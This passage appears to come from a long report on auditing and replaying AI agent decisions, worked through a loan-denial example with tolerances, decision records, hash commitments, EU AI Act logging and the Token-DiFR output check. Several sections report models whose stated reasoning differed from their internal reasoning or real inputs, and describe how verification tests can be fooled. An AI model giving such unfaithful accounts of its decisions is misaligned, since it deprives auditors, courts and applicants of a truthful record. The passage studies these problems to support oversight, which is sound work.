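In the last reconstruction, the identity-theft service had timed out, but the original log shows only that the agent called it. In the replay, the service responds that there is no report. A reviewer who doesn't know about the timeout cannot tell whether the lender received the same answer. This leaves the applicant's and the supervisor's questions open. The court's question is unaffected because the score doesn't use the service. A reviewer who compared only the log entries would find nothing wrong, which is the mistake the classifier made when it had only the graph. The service's outage records might show whether it answered the original call.

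The court's answers would depend on the lawsuit. If the applicant sued the lender for ignoring a report of identity theft, the missing result would also be unresolved for the court.

### Small differences that add up

The third reconstruction was easy because 0.612 is a long way from 0.55. Closer to the cutoff, a tolerance can give contradictory answers. With a tolerance of 0.01, these comparisons give:

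- 0.541 and 0.548 match, because they differ by 0.007.
- 0.548 and 0.555 match, because they also differ by 0.007.
- 0.541 and 0.555 do not match, because they differ by 0.014.

The scores 0.548 and 0.555 also lie on opposite sides of the cutoff, because only 0.555 leads to a denial. Closeness is not transitive, since A can match B and B can match C without A matching C, so it cannot sort scores into the groups that Han's definition needs. The score 0.548 would have to share a group with both 0.541 and 0.555, which are too far apart to share one. Han suggests refining measures of semantic distance to compare traces better, but any rule that treats texts as equivalent when their distance is small enough can have the same defect.

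*AgentLens* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to compare how coding agents work. It treats two commands with the same general function as equivalent if their token similarity is above 0.5. The similarity is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of different tokens in both. Suppose each word is a token and an agent runs these searches:

- A: search records income 2024
- B: search records income 2025
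- C: search records debt 2025

A and B share three of five different words, as do B and C, so each pair has a similarity of 0.6. A and C share only two of six, or 0.33. Under this rule, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Even the match between A and B could be wrong if the reviewer cares which year's income the agent looked up.

The problem gets worse over time for a lender that updates its model regularly. Suppose every update lowers the applicant's original score of 0.612 by 0.009. Each new version passes a comparison with the one before it because the difference is below 0.01. After six updates the score is 0.558, and after seven it is 0.549, so the application is no longer denied even though every comparison passed. Real updates would probably move the score in both directions, but a test that only compares neighbouring versions would not detect a steady drift.

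The lender therefore has to compare each new version with the one that made the decision, or with that version's stored results. In this example, the second update would already fail, because the score would have moved by 0.018. The lender also has to check whether the decision changed, since a single update can change it even when the score stays within the tolerance, as happened in case 2270.

A rule that gives every output exactly one label avoids the contradiction. Two outputs match if they have the same label, so if A matches B and B matches C, A must match C. Raitses (2026), in *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence*, calls such a rule an equivalence policy. In a demonstration with a route-finding program, two routes counted as the same only if they passed through the same points in the same order. Doubling one weight in the program's cost calculation left the 16-point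 route unchanged, while doubling another produced a different route with 14 points.

For the lender, the labels could be the permitted decisions. The scores 0.541 and 0.548 would then be in the same group, and 0.555 would be in the group of denials. Rounding also groups scores, but the boundaries between its groups can differ from the boundaries between decisions. To two decimal places, 0.546 and 0.554 both round to 0.55, although only 0.554 leads to a denial.

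Labels can also leave out too much. Scores of 0.555 and 0.95 both lead to a denial, but the difference matters to an applicant who wants to know how close she came to avoiding denial. Raitses acknowledges that different policies generally produce different results from the same output, so the choice of policy still needs a justification.

### Who decides what is immaterial

A lender that can decide which differences are immaterial will be tempted to include the embarrassing ones. The choice can change the figures substantially. When Han ignored numbers and compared only actions, more than twice as many single-agent cases matched on the smaller model. A firm that tried both rules and published only the higher figure would mislead readers even though the figure was correct.

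Exact reproduction leaves less room for this, but it would also reject the harmless reconstructions in the loan example. It is better to fix the whole comparison rule, like a tolerance, before anyone sees the results. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends that in future studies, researchers decide what to record and how to compare it before they collect any data.

Raitses's software makes later changes to the rule visible. It calculates an identifier from the text of the policy, and the identifiers of the resulting decisions depend on it, so changing the policy changes all of these identifiers. However, the same text produces the same identifier whenever it is calculated, so the identifier does not prove that the policy existed before the decision. The lender could prove that by giving the identifier to its supervisor before making the decision.

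A lender cannot always set the rule before the decision, because applicants raise questions nobody expected. In that case, the lender and the reviewer can agree on the question and the rule after the complaint arrives, as long as they do so before anyone runs the replay.

A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. Pang and colleagues tested a detector with 42 changes that should have affected a decision and 27 that should not. It correctly ignored all 27 but missed six of the 42, each of which raised an amount from 50,000 to 50,001. The true threshold was 50,000, but the researchers had set the detector to alert at 55,000 before the test. Fixing the rule in advance stopped them from adjusting it to suit the results and made the error easy to find.

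The lender also has to report unresolved cases. Suppose it reviews 100 decisions and finds 80 equivalent, 5 materially different and 15 unresolved. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives a success rate of 94 percent (80 of 85), and counting them as equivalent gives 95 percent. The lender knows only that the rate is between 80 and 95 percent.

Reporting alone may not be enough, because a lender that keeps fewer records can turn a critical difference into an unresolved one. Pang and colleagues remove this advantage when a company wants to release a revised system by failing the system if even one critical case is unresolved. A reviewer of past decisions could similarly refuse to accept an unresolved case as a match, so the party that could have kept the missing record would bear the consequences.

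People can also learn from a published rule what reviewers don't check. Blass warns that someone who knows an observer's blind spots can exploit them. If a lender knows that its supervisor compares only the names of tools, it has little reason to take care over their inputs. Occasional checks in more detail than the rule requires would reduce this risk.

### What the same legal result leaves out

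The definition also depends on who is judging equivalence. Blass argues that supporters of replacing parts of the court system with computers usually look only at whether the computer reaches the same legal decision for the same reasons. They in effect treat the court system as the only observer. For that observer, two processes are equivalent if the difference between them could not be grounds for an appeal.

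This test covers some features of the process as well as the result. A defendant who never had a chance to object to evidence may be able to appeal, even if the evidence was admissible. But it excludes errors that courts consider harmless. If a judge wrongly tells a jury to apply too high a standard of guilt and the jury convicts anyway, the conviction stands. A system that regularly made this mistake would therefore count as equivalent to one that never did.

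People in a dispute also care about things that no court would correct, such as whether they could tell their side of the story and whether their lawyer was rude. Blass compares the legal system to a kidney. A dialysis machine may be equivalent to a kidney in how it cleans blood, but not for the person attached to it.

The denied applicant is in a similar position. The missing confirmation was benign for her because she had asked only about facts and checks. But she may have expected a person to open her file before the lender turned her down. If she asks whether anyone did, the same difference becomes material, and a replay that adds a confirmation gives her the wrong answer. An accurate reconstruction can show her that nobody opened the file, but it cannot make up for the missing review.

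Blass concludes that no replacement for part of the legal system can be equivalent for everyone, because somebody will always notice and care about a change. Equivalence for everyone would therefore be an impossible standard for reconstructions, so it is more useful to state whose question a reconstruction answers than to call it simply equivalent.

Some of these questions concern more than one decision. Blass points out that an automated system could change the pattern of rulings while each ruling remained acceptable on appeal. Similarly, a lender could reconstruct each denial accurately, but no single file would show that the lender now turns down far more people from one neighbourhood than before.

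## What has to be recorded when the decision is made

The lender in the loan example can work out what to record by starting from the questions that reviewers are likely to ask. For each question, it lists the courses of events that would lead to different answers. It then keeps whatever a reader would need to tell them apart:

| Question | Courses of events to tell apart | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
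| Which facts counted against the applicant? | The agent read the old credit file, or the newer one | The file as the agent received it, the model version and the score |
| Did the lender check for identity theft? | The service found a report, found none, or timed out | The service's response, including any error |
| Did an officer confirm that the file was complete? | An officer did, or nobody did | The officer's name, the time and the documents the officer opened |
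| Did the letter give the real reasons? | The letter listed the main factors behind the score, or other ones | The letter as sent, and the method for choosing the reasons |

The list omits the exact wording of the agent's internal notes because none of these answers depends on it. The entries must describe what happened in this case. Cobbe and colleagues warn against relying on written procedures, since daily practice tends to differ from them. For example, a manual requiring officers to confirm every file is weak evidence that an officer confirmed a particular file.

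### How much information the record needs

Han proves a lower limit on how much information such a record must carry. Suppose a lender denies applications on one of three grounds: low income (half of denials), missed payments (a quarter) or unverified employment (a quarter). The denial alone doesn't show which ground applied. If the reviewer needs to know only the ground, the denials fall into three equivalence classes, and the record has to identify the right one.

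Information theory measures the reader's uncertainty in bits. Learning that something with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for low income and 2 bits for each of the other grounds. The average is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

The lender can do this by writing 0 for low income, 10 for missed payments and 11 for unverified employment. Half of the denials take one binary digit and the rest take two, so 1,000 denials take about 1,500 digits, or less than 200 bytes. No code that always identifies the ground uses fewer digits on average.

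Han's general rule is

H(B) ≥ H([T]σ | Y)

Here B is the record and H(B) is the amount of information in it. Y is the outcome, and [T]σ is the class of materially equivalent traces under the evidentiary standard σ. The right-hand side is the average uncertainty that remains about the class once the reader knows the outcome.

A stricter standard raises the limit. If the lender also used two methods of calculating income, each equally likely regardless of the ground, a reviewer who needed to know both the ground and the method would need 2.5 bits. Outcomes that can be reached in only one way lower the average. If 40 percent of applications are approved, all in the same way, and the reviewer needs only the ground for the rest, the average over all applications is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 bits.

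Meeting the limit isn't enough, because H(B) measures all the information in the record, whatever it is about. If the lender stored 1,000 random binary digits with each denial, H(B) would be 1,000 bits, but the reader would learn nothing about which ground applied. Han therefore also considers the uncertainty that remains after someone has read the record, H([T]σ | Y, B). With the random digits, this uncertainty is still 1.5 bits. If the record shows only whether the ground was low income, the uncertainty is 0 bits for half of the denials and 1 bit for the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. A record that always identifies the ground reduces it to 0.

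Han uses the limit to measure the verifiability gap in bits, which gives that formula the unit it lacked. But the gap in bits is zero for the lender with the random digits, so a supervisor could not approve a record based on that gap alone.

Han shows that when one agent in a chain drops a fact, later agents cannot recover it, so the lender has to record the fact before any agent drops it.

A useful record will be far larger than the minimum. An applicant can't use the digits 10 without an explanation of the code, and has no reason to believe them. The calculation also assumes the lender knows the reviewer's question in advance.

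### Ten questions for a decision record

In the November 2026 paper on record sufficiency, Brandes calls a record sufficient if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, bound it (work out what it may be relied on for), re-derive it and challenge it. The record's statements about the decision must also be true. If nobody can re-derive the decision, for instance because it rested on an officer's judgment, the record can still be sufficient if it explains why.

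Brandes argues for ten questions that every decision record should answer. The test for each is to leave it unanswered and see whether the reader can still do all four things. The answers below are for the loan denial:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who was it? | The applicant asserted that she qualified for the loan |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Nobody could tell from her application alone |
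| What material did the decision rest on? | Her credit file and the employment check |
| Who or what decided? | The scoring model, under authority from the credit committee |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The lender denies scores of 0.55 or above, and hers was 0.612 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | A denial of this application only |
| What does the status not establish? | That she would have failed to repay |
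| What must stay true for the status to hold? | The credit file is hers and is correct |
| Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts not? | The score, but not the officer's check of the file |
| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Errors in the file, at the lender's complaints office |

The argument supports including each question, but it does not prove that the ten are enough.

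Brandes also separates four properties of a record. Conformance covers what a program can check without understanding the case, such as whether the required fields are present and the dates are in a possible order. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. "Contact the responsible department" fills the field about challenging the decision but may not help the applicant much. Fidelity means that the record is true, and checking it requires evidence from outside the record. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes may still be wrong.

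### Valid records with little in them

To see how much a program can check, Brandes wrote three invented records and made 164 copies, each with one defect. Brandes then ran them through a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must contain:

| Defect | Copies | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for this type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
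| Parts of the record do not fit together | 30 | 0 |

Three more checks caught the remaining 113. Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so these figures do not predict how many faults the checks would find in real records.

The schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Another record passed all four checks even though Brandes had changed a dissenting vote in it to agreement. A third record also passed. It accurately described a decision that misapplied its own rule, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

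Real records have similar weaknesses. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict someone's content or account must submit a statement of reasons to a public database. The database's format allows full answers to four of Brandes's questions and partial answers to two. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it or how to challenge it. In 25 statements from 25 platforms, the free text mentioned these four subjects only twice.

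Even where a field exists, platforms often don't use it properly. The format has a field for explaining why the content fell under the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements had no free text explaining this (24 on a stricter reading). One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement.

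The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. The versions that platforms send to affected users may also be better, since the Act requires those versions to explain how to seek redress.

### Six conditions for a replay

A record can pass Brandes's test even if nobody can run the system again. A lender that wants its decisions to be replayable has to keep more. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists six conditions for a replay in which a reviewer changes something about the original situation to see whether the decision changes:

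1. The record identifies the exact model, including its version or checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model).
2. Someone can rebuild the full context, including the inputs, the descriptions of the tools and any relevant memory or policy.
3. The record contains the random seed or the sampling settings, or states how much the results can vary.
4. It shows what any monitor, meaning a person or program supervising the agent, was able to see.
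5. It contains the permissions and policies in force.
6. It describes the environment and the tools' side effects well enough for someone to set them up again.

The record has to include the monitors and permissions in place because a reviewer cannot alter a condition without knowing what it was. For example, to test whether the agent would have acted differently without permission to send the letter, the reviewer has to know that it had this permission.

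Han's credit model easily meets most of these conditions because it makes no random choices and calls no tools. A bank that rents its model can't preserve it, but Han points out that the bank can keep inputs, tool results and the messages between agents without the provider's help. Such a bank is therefore safer putting its effort into these records.

Solozobov scored four existing logs on twelve items, giving each item 1 if it was present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing. Public logs from a coding agent and a web-research agent both averaged 0.458. A log from Inspect, a testing program of the UK AI Security Institute, averaged 0.667, but that run used a stand-in instead of a real model. A log that Solozobov wrote as a well-documented example averaged 0.833. None of the four met the conditions for a replay. Both public logs referred to a model without identifying its exact version. They also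 had different gaps despite their equal scores, so a reviewer would need the list of missing items as well as the average.

All four logs failed, but the scoring program never gives full marks for the item on policies, so no log could have passed. Of the six conditions, the program tests only the one on the model's version and part of the one on permissions and policies. The missing model versions are better evidence than the overall failures, because the program does give full marks for an exact version and the constructed log received them. Four logs are also too few to estimate how common the problem is, and nobody had prepared the public ones for an audit.

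### Proving that nobody changed the record

Logs are ordinary files, so someone with access can rewrite them to show events that never happened, as intruders often do to hide a break-in (Kroll and colleagues, *Accountable Algorithms*, 2017). Organisations therefore restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to a separate machine. According to Ren and colleagues, US rules require securities brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or to keep an audit trail from which they can restore altered or deleted ones.

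A hash lets an outsider check a record without trusting the organisation's storage. On the day of the denial, the lender calculates the hash of its record and deposits it with the supervisor. If the applicant later complains, the supervisor calculates the hash of the record the lender now produces and compares it with the deposited one. If the two differ, the record has changed.

The supervisor can't normally work out a record from its hash, but may be able to guess a short record. If the record contains only one of three possible grounds, the supervisor can hash all three and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by using a commitment, which means adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping the number secret until the record has to be disclosed.

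A matching commitment proves that the record existed in its present form when the lender deposited the commitment, but not that the record was true. The lender could also deposit commitments to two versions of the record and later disclose the more convenient one, unless the supervisor accepts only one commitment for each numbered decision.

A commitment also does not prove that the record is complete. If the lender left out the identity-theft service's timeout before calculating the hash, the hash will still match the record. Brandes relies here on work by Zhao and colleagues, who showed that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. Sending each applicant the commitment with the decision letter would make it hard for the lender to deny later that it decided the application, but the lender could still have omitted a step from the record.

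Commitments are also useful for rules and random choices. *Accountable Algorithms* describes a decision-maker who reruns a program with random elements until it gives the desired result. A computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes, and the chosen outcome will look legitimate because it could have come up by chance. The decision-maker can prevent this by committing to the rule and the random seed in advance, but only if it cannot choose the seed or the order of the cases to suit itself.

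A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone verify a statement without seeing the data behind it, so an organisation can show that it applied its rule without revealing the rule. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk summary, describes logs that combine such proofs with commitments so that the public can check that every decision followed the same policy. Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, also a talk summary, adds that all or part of the policy can stay secret. A lender could use such a proof to show that it had applied its committed formula to an applicant's committed data, but not that the data were correct.

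### Horizon and the trouble with system records

The Post Office cases in England show how much harm a false system record can do. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office treated it as money the subpostmaster owed, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters.

In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won a High Court ruling about the Post Office's Horizon system in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*. Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could make shortfalls appear where none existed. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) concludes that parties need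 a realistic case with careful evidence from experts and witnesses. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former subpostmasters whose prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data.

Daily hashes of the accounts would have exposed later changes, but they would not have shown whether a recorded shortfall was real. Rerunning the same software on the same data might have repeated the bug. A better check on a shortfall is a record that the system did not produce, such as a bank's list of the same transactions or a count of the cash.

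An organisation that relies on a system's figures should therefore also keep the reports of faults known at the time and a log of every change staff made behind the scenes, including who made it and why. In the loan example, the lender's records might correctly show that the credit bureau reported a missed payment. If the bureau had an open fault report about payments assigned to the wrong person, the applicant would need that report too.

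### What an agent writes about itself

An agent's explanation of its own decision is weak evidence of why it acted, though it is easy to store and read. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents much as an auditor would. They put the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence last, below the firm's internal logs, repeated runs and tests, inspection of the model, and confirmation from outside the firm. They advise firms not to sign off any stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's account.

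They report other reasons for this caution besides the insider-trading experiment. In a contest where models traded real money, one model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. In another experiment, models classified financial data, and the inputs they said had mattered did not match the ones that had driven their answers. Some developers also train models by rewarding them for profitable trades or well-structured answers, which shapes the reasoning text and makes it a less reliable record of how the model decided.

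More text can't make up for an unreliable record. Han multiplies coverage (the share of material steps recorded) by faithfulness (how well the records match the real causes of the decision, from 0 to 1). If coverage is 0.9 and faithfulness is 0.5, the product is 0.45, and recording every remaining step would raise it only to 0.5. These numbers would be hard to determine in practice, but a firm that already stores pages of an agent's reasoning will usually gain more from an independent record than from more pages.

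The lender should still keep the explanation, because people may have relied on it. In the grants case, the explanations that Fox copied from ChatGPT were excellent evidence of what the officials had adopted, even though they did not reliably show how ChatGPT had reached its answers. A loan officer who approves a denial after reading an agent's summary has relied on that text in the same way, even if the summary is false.

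The other evidence is often missing. Ren and colleagues looked for five things in studies of trading agents: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. Many of these studies were about the agents' performance, so the result does not show what records firms keep.

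### When people write for the audit

People can also change what they record because they know someone will check it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who work with or manage algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details.

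But 23 reported that employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversing them after the audit. Commitments made before the audit would have exposed those edits, but not figures that somebody had manipulated from the start.

A record can also mislead when every entry is true. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which employees required to come to the office swipe their badge, stay briefly and leave. The log correctly shows that they entered the building, but a manager would be wrong to read it as a day's attendance. Similarly, if a lender measures only whether its officers clicked "confirmed", some may click without opening the file. Recording which documents they opened, and for how long, would make this harder, but it would also mean monitoring the officers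 more closely.

The survey can't show how common falsification is, because the participants were recruited through an online platform, most had five years' experience or less, and they described their own workplaces. A single account of mass edits proves only that they happen, but that is still a good reason not to treat a complete set of records as proof that staff followed the procedure.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

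The AI Act will require organisations to keep some of these records. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep any logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

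After a postponement in July 2026, these duties are scheduled to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act does not list algorithmic trading, so Ren and colleagues doubt that the logging duty would apply directly to a trading agent.

Six months may be too short for a legal dispute. In the grants case, Judge McMahon ordered a proper search for documents more than eight months after the cancellations. If the officials had deleted the prompts and spreadsheets after six months, the plaintiffs would have lost some of their best evidence. A lender should therefore base its retention period on how long applicants have to complain or sue, and treat six months as the minimum.

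Following Article 12 also doesn't guarantee that a lender can reconstruct a particular denial. The logs are meant to help detect risks and monitor how the system operates. A log with the time, model version and score of every application could serve those purposes but omit the credit file and the officer's confirmation. A lender with only such a log will find it hard to satisfy Article 86's right to an explanation.

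### The cost of keeping everything

Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything to avoid these choices, because the storage needs can be vast, reviewers may be unable to find what matters, and the records can expose personal information. They recommend records that are relevant to the likely reviewers, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

For a single lender, storage may be the smallest of these problems. If it makes 100,000 decisions a year and each trace takes 2 megabytes, the traces take up 200 gigabytes a year. A model with 14 billion weights takes about 28 gigabytes in BF16, and the lender has to save each version only once. Running an old version again can be harder, because it may need software and hardware that the lender has since replaced. Han also expects a firm to lose speed and flexibility by keeping good evidence. A lender that has to preserve every version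 and tool response can't change its system as freely.

If the evidence is too expensive, Han suggests giving the system less authority, for instance by requiring a person to approve large loans. The lender then has less to prove about the system but needs a record of what the person saw and did. If nobody can distinguish the person's approval from an automatic click, the lender would still have almost as much to prove about the system.

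Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. A complete trace of a loan application may contain the applicant's income, debts and employer, and sometimes details about other people. Hackers could steal it, and the police or the lender's own marketing department might want to use it for other purposes. Only 18 of the 100 people in Chappidi and colleagues' survey agreed that such reuse was a concern for their organisation's records.

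The lender can leave out details that don't affect any reviewer's answer, and it can delete others once they no longer matter. An applicant's exact income may matter only if she complains that the lender misread it, so the lender could delete the figure once the time for complaints has passed.

Publishing commitments can also separate what the public sees from what a court sees. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes this for court-approved surveillance, where early disclosure could warn the target. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they were consistent. They would also calculate overall statistics together without sharing their data. A lender could similarly publish commitments to its denials and open an individual record only for the applicant, the supervisor or a court.

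The lender still has to keep the record behind each commitment for as long as someone may need it, because nobody can recover the contents from the hash. If the lender deleted the record, the applicant could prove that the lender had committed to something, but not what it was.

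## How to test whether a reconstruction is equivalent

A lender that has kept the old model, the inputs and the tool responses can replay a disputed denial and compare the result with its record. The choices the tester makes before the replay determine how much a match proves.

### Setting up the replay

Suppose the applicant in the loan example asks whether the lender checked that the debts were hers. Her question determines what to compare, in this case the call to the identity-theft service and its response. The tester writes down the question and the comparison rule, then lists what the replay will hold constant. According to *Replayable Financial Agents*, the list should cover the model, the prompt, the tools, the program that extracts the decision from the agent's text, the rule for when the agent stops, and the state of outside services.

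The outside services need the most thought. If the agent queries the live credit bureau, a changed result may come from the agent or from a newer credit file. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes this as comparing "two different worlds". Giving the agent the stored responses avoids the problem, but only for requests it made in the original run. The tester also needs a rule for new requests, such as stopping the run and counting it as a mismatch. Returning an empty result would be worse because the agent could mistake it for a clean credit report.

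Some tools also have side effects. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* proposes that every tool's documentation state whether the tool has any and whether they can be undone. A tester can repeat a lookup, but has to use a stand-in for the tool that sends denial letters. If the tools change a simulated database, the tester has to reset it before each run, or the second replay will start from the data the first one changed.

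Every attempt, including failed ones, should have its own number and stay in the file. Otherwise a lender could retry until it got a match and show only that run.

After comparing the runs, the tester should read the cases that changed. In case DQ-030 from Khatchadourian's older runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash escalated a faulty data entry in all three runs, but only one run called the tool that alerts a person. The other two made the same two lookups in opposite orders. The order probably doesn't matter, but the missing call might if the rules required a person to see the case.

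Averages can hide such cases. In 800 runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, the agreement score was 99.625 percent for both decisions and tool sequences, even though the two did not always vary together. In case DQ-011, one run in eight skipped the repair but kept the usual decision. In DQ-040, one run in eight made the usual tool calls but reached a different decision. The first difference lowered the score for tool sequences and the second lowered the score for decisions by the same amount, so the averages stayed equal.

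The tester also has to check that the records are complete, since records with the same omissions can appear to agree. When Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, a check for required tools detected the deletions in only 24, because the other cases had no required tools. Comparing each record with a second one, made by the software that carried out the calls, revealed the deletions in all 48.

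Finally, the tester reports how many of the planned replays could not be compared, and why.

### Token-DiFR

A strict comparison of texts fails when harmless rounding changes one word, and a loose one may accept text from the wrong model. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to distinguish these situations. DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". The method assumes that a provider generated a text under an agreed specification, which covers the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. A verifier then weighs two hypotheses:

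- H₀: the provider followed the specification, and any differences are harmless numerical noise.
- H₁: the provider departed from it, for example by using another model or temperature.

The verifier feeds the stored text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the stored text before it. An early difference therefore can't affect the rest of the comparison. This is also often three to five times faster than generating the text again.

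To choose a token, the model gives each candidate *i* a raw score ℓᵢ. Many programs then add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and pick the candidate with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The seed fixes the random numbers, so the verifier can recreate them. The Token-DiFR score of a stored token is the highest total minus the stored token's own total. In this invented example, the temperature is 1 and the model is about to write a word in a letter:

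| Candidate | Raw score | Random number | Total | Token-DiFR score if this word was stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused | 4.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0 |
| denied | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| approved | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The trusted copy would write "refused". If the stored letter has "denied" instead, the score is only 0.1, which slightly different rounding on the provider's computer could explain. Rounding would hardly explain a score of 3.3 for "approved". Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model writes "approved" at this point about 1 percent of the time, which makes the word unusual but possible.

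A single token is rarely enough evidence, so the verifier caps extreme scores and then averages the scores over many tokens. To decide how high an average must be to raise suspicion, the verifier first needs runs known to be correct. Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct models on two types of GPU, with and without splitting the work across four GPUs. They then introduced deliberate errors, such as the wrong seed or a 4-bit copy of the model, which stores the weights much less precisely to save memory.

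Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. With Llama 3.1 8B, at least 99 percent of tokens in the honest runs had scores that rounded to zero. With the 4-bit copy, the highest-scoring 1 percent of tokens scored 1.04 or more.

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested, show how much text the method needs. The AUC here is the chance that a sample from the 4-bit copy has a higher average than an honest sample of the same length:

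| Tokens in the sample | AUC for the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 |
| 30 | 0.867 |
| 100 | 0.978 |
| 300 | 0.999 |

On a stricter measure, which considers only false-alarm rates below 1 percent, the result was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. Smaller departures were harder to detect. When the honest runs came from different GPUs, even 10,000 tokens were not enough to reliably detect that the provider had used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

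A lender could therefore check a long letter this way, but not a one-word verdict. It could pool many verdicts from the same day, but this would test that day's system as a whole and might miss a problem with any one verdict.

The test also depends on which honest runs are used to calibrate it. Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct Qwen model with another widely used program and got an average score of 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. They judged this difference too large to count as noise and left those runs out of the main calibration. A lender that included them would have a much looser test.

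A high score doesn't prove cheating either. When the researchers checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, two of the high-scoring services used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

The verifier needs the model's weights and the seed, so customers cannot use the method on closed models. The lender must also commit to the seed before the decision. Otherwise, it could try different seeds until the model produced the verdict the lender wanted.

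### Other ways to check the output

Some tests compare only the overall distribution of outputs. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that takes a single answer from a service for each prompt, generates typically 100 answers with a trusted copy, and checks whether the service's answers rank among them as they would if the trusted copy had produced them. Such tests don't need the seed, and some work without any access to the service's internals. They can show that a service has changed since last month, but they are poor at checking a single letter, because the same distribution can produce many different letters.

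Tests based on average cross-entropy can be easier to fool than Token-DiFR. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the words in a text are according to the trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average cross-entropy matched that of the correct model. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

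Checking fingerprints of the model's internal calculations requires much less text. The provider saves a compressed version of some of the numbers inside the model as it writes, and the verifier later recalculates them. One such method detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens. But matching fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match a proof of "reconstructability". A lender could write a flattering explanation itself, run the model over it and store the fingerprints, which would then match. Token-DiFR would probably expose the substitution, since the model would have chosen different words with the recorded seed.

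Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest guarantee, but they are very slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a 300-token letter would take about nine days. Another system, from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token text from a model with 13 billion weights, after 23 days of preparation. A proof about a short formula like Han's credit model requires far less calculation.

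### Faults that a tolerance cannot see

Token-DiFR works because the mistakes it tests for usually cause larger differences than ordinary noise does. This isn't true of the faults Chen studied, which were in the final scaling step of a quantised calculation.

Chen took the inputs to 196 layers of a small Qwen3 model and ran them through a reference calculation with deliberate faults. Five of the faults were in the final scaling step, such as rounding an extra time or cutting off digits instead of rounding. Others included giving the two calculations different inputs. Chen varied how many outputs each fault affected and used two types of scales, which gave 8,232 test cells. Chen then ran a set of checks for comparing kernels.

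The checks caught every case of different inputs, but they never detected four of the five scaling faults in any of the 4,704 cells with those faults. They detected the fifth only with power-of-two scales, where correct kernels must agree exactly and no tolerance is needed. In many cells, the fault had not changed any output, so there was nothing to detect. When a scaling fault did change an output, the largest change was one step, the distance to the next number the format can represent.

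Legitimate kernels can differ by one step too. In the earlier three-digit calculator example, the two correct orders of multiplication gave 2.40 and 2.41. Suppose a faulty calculator returns 2.39. That answer and the correct 2.41 both differ from 2.40 by 0.01, so any tolerance around 2.40 either accepts both or rejects both.

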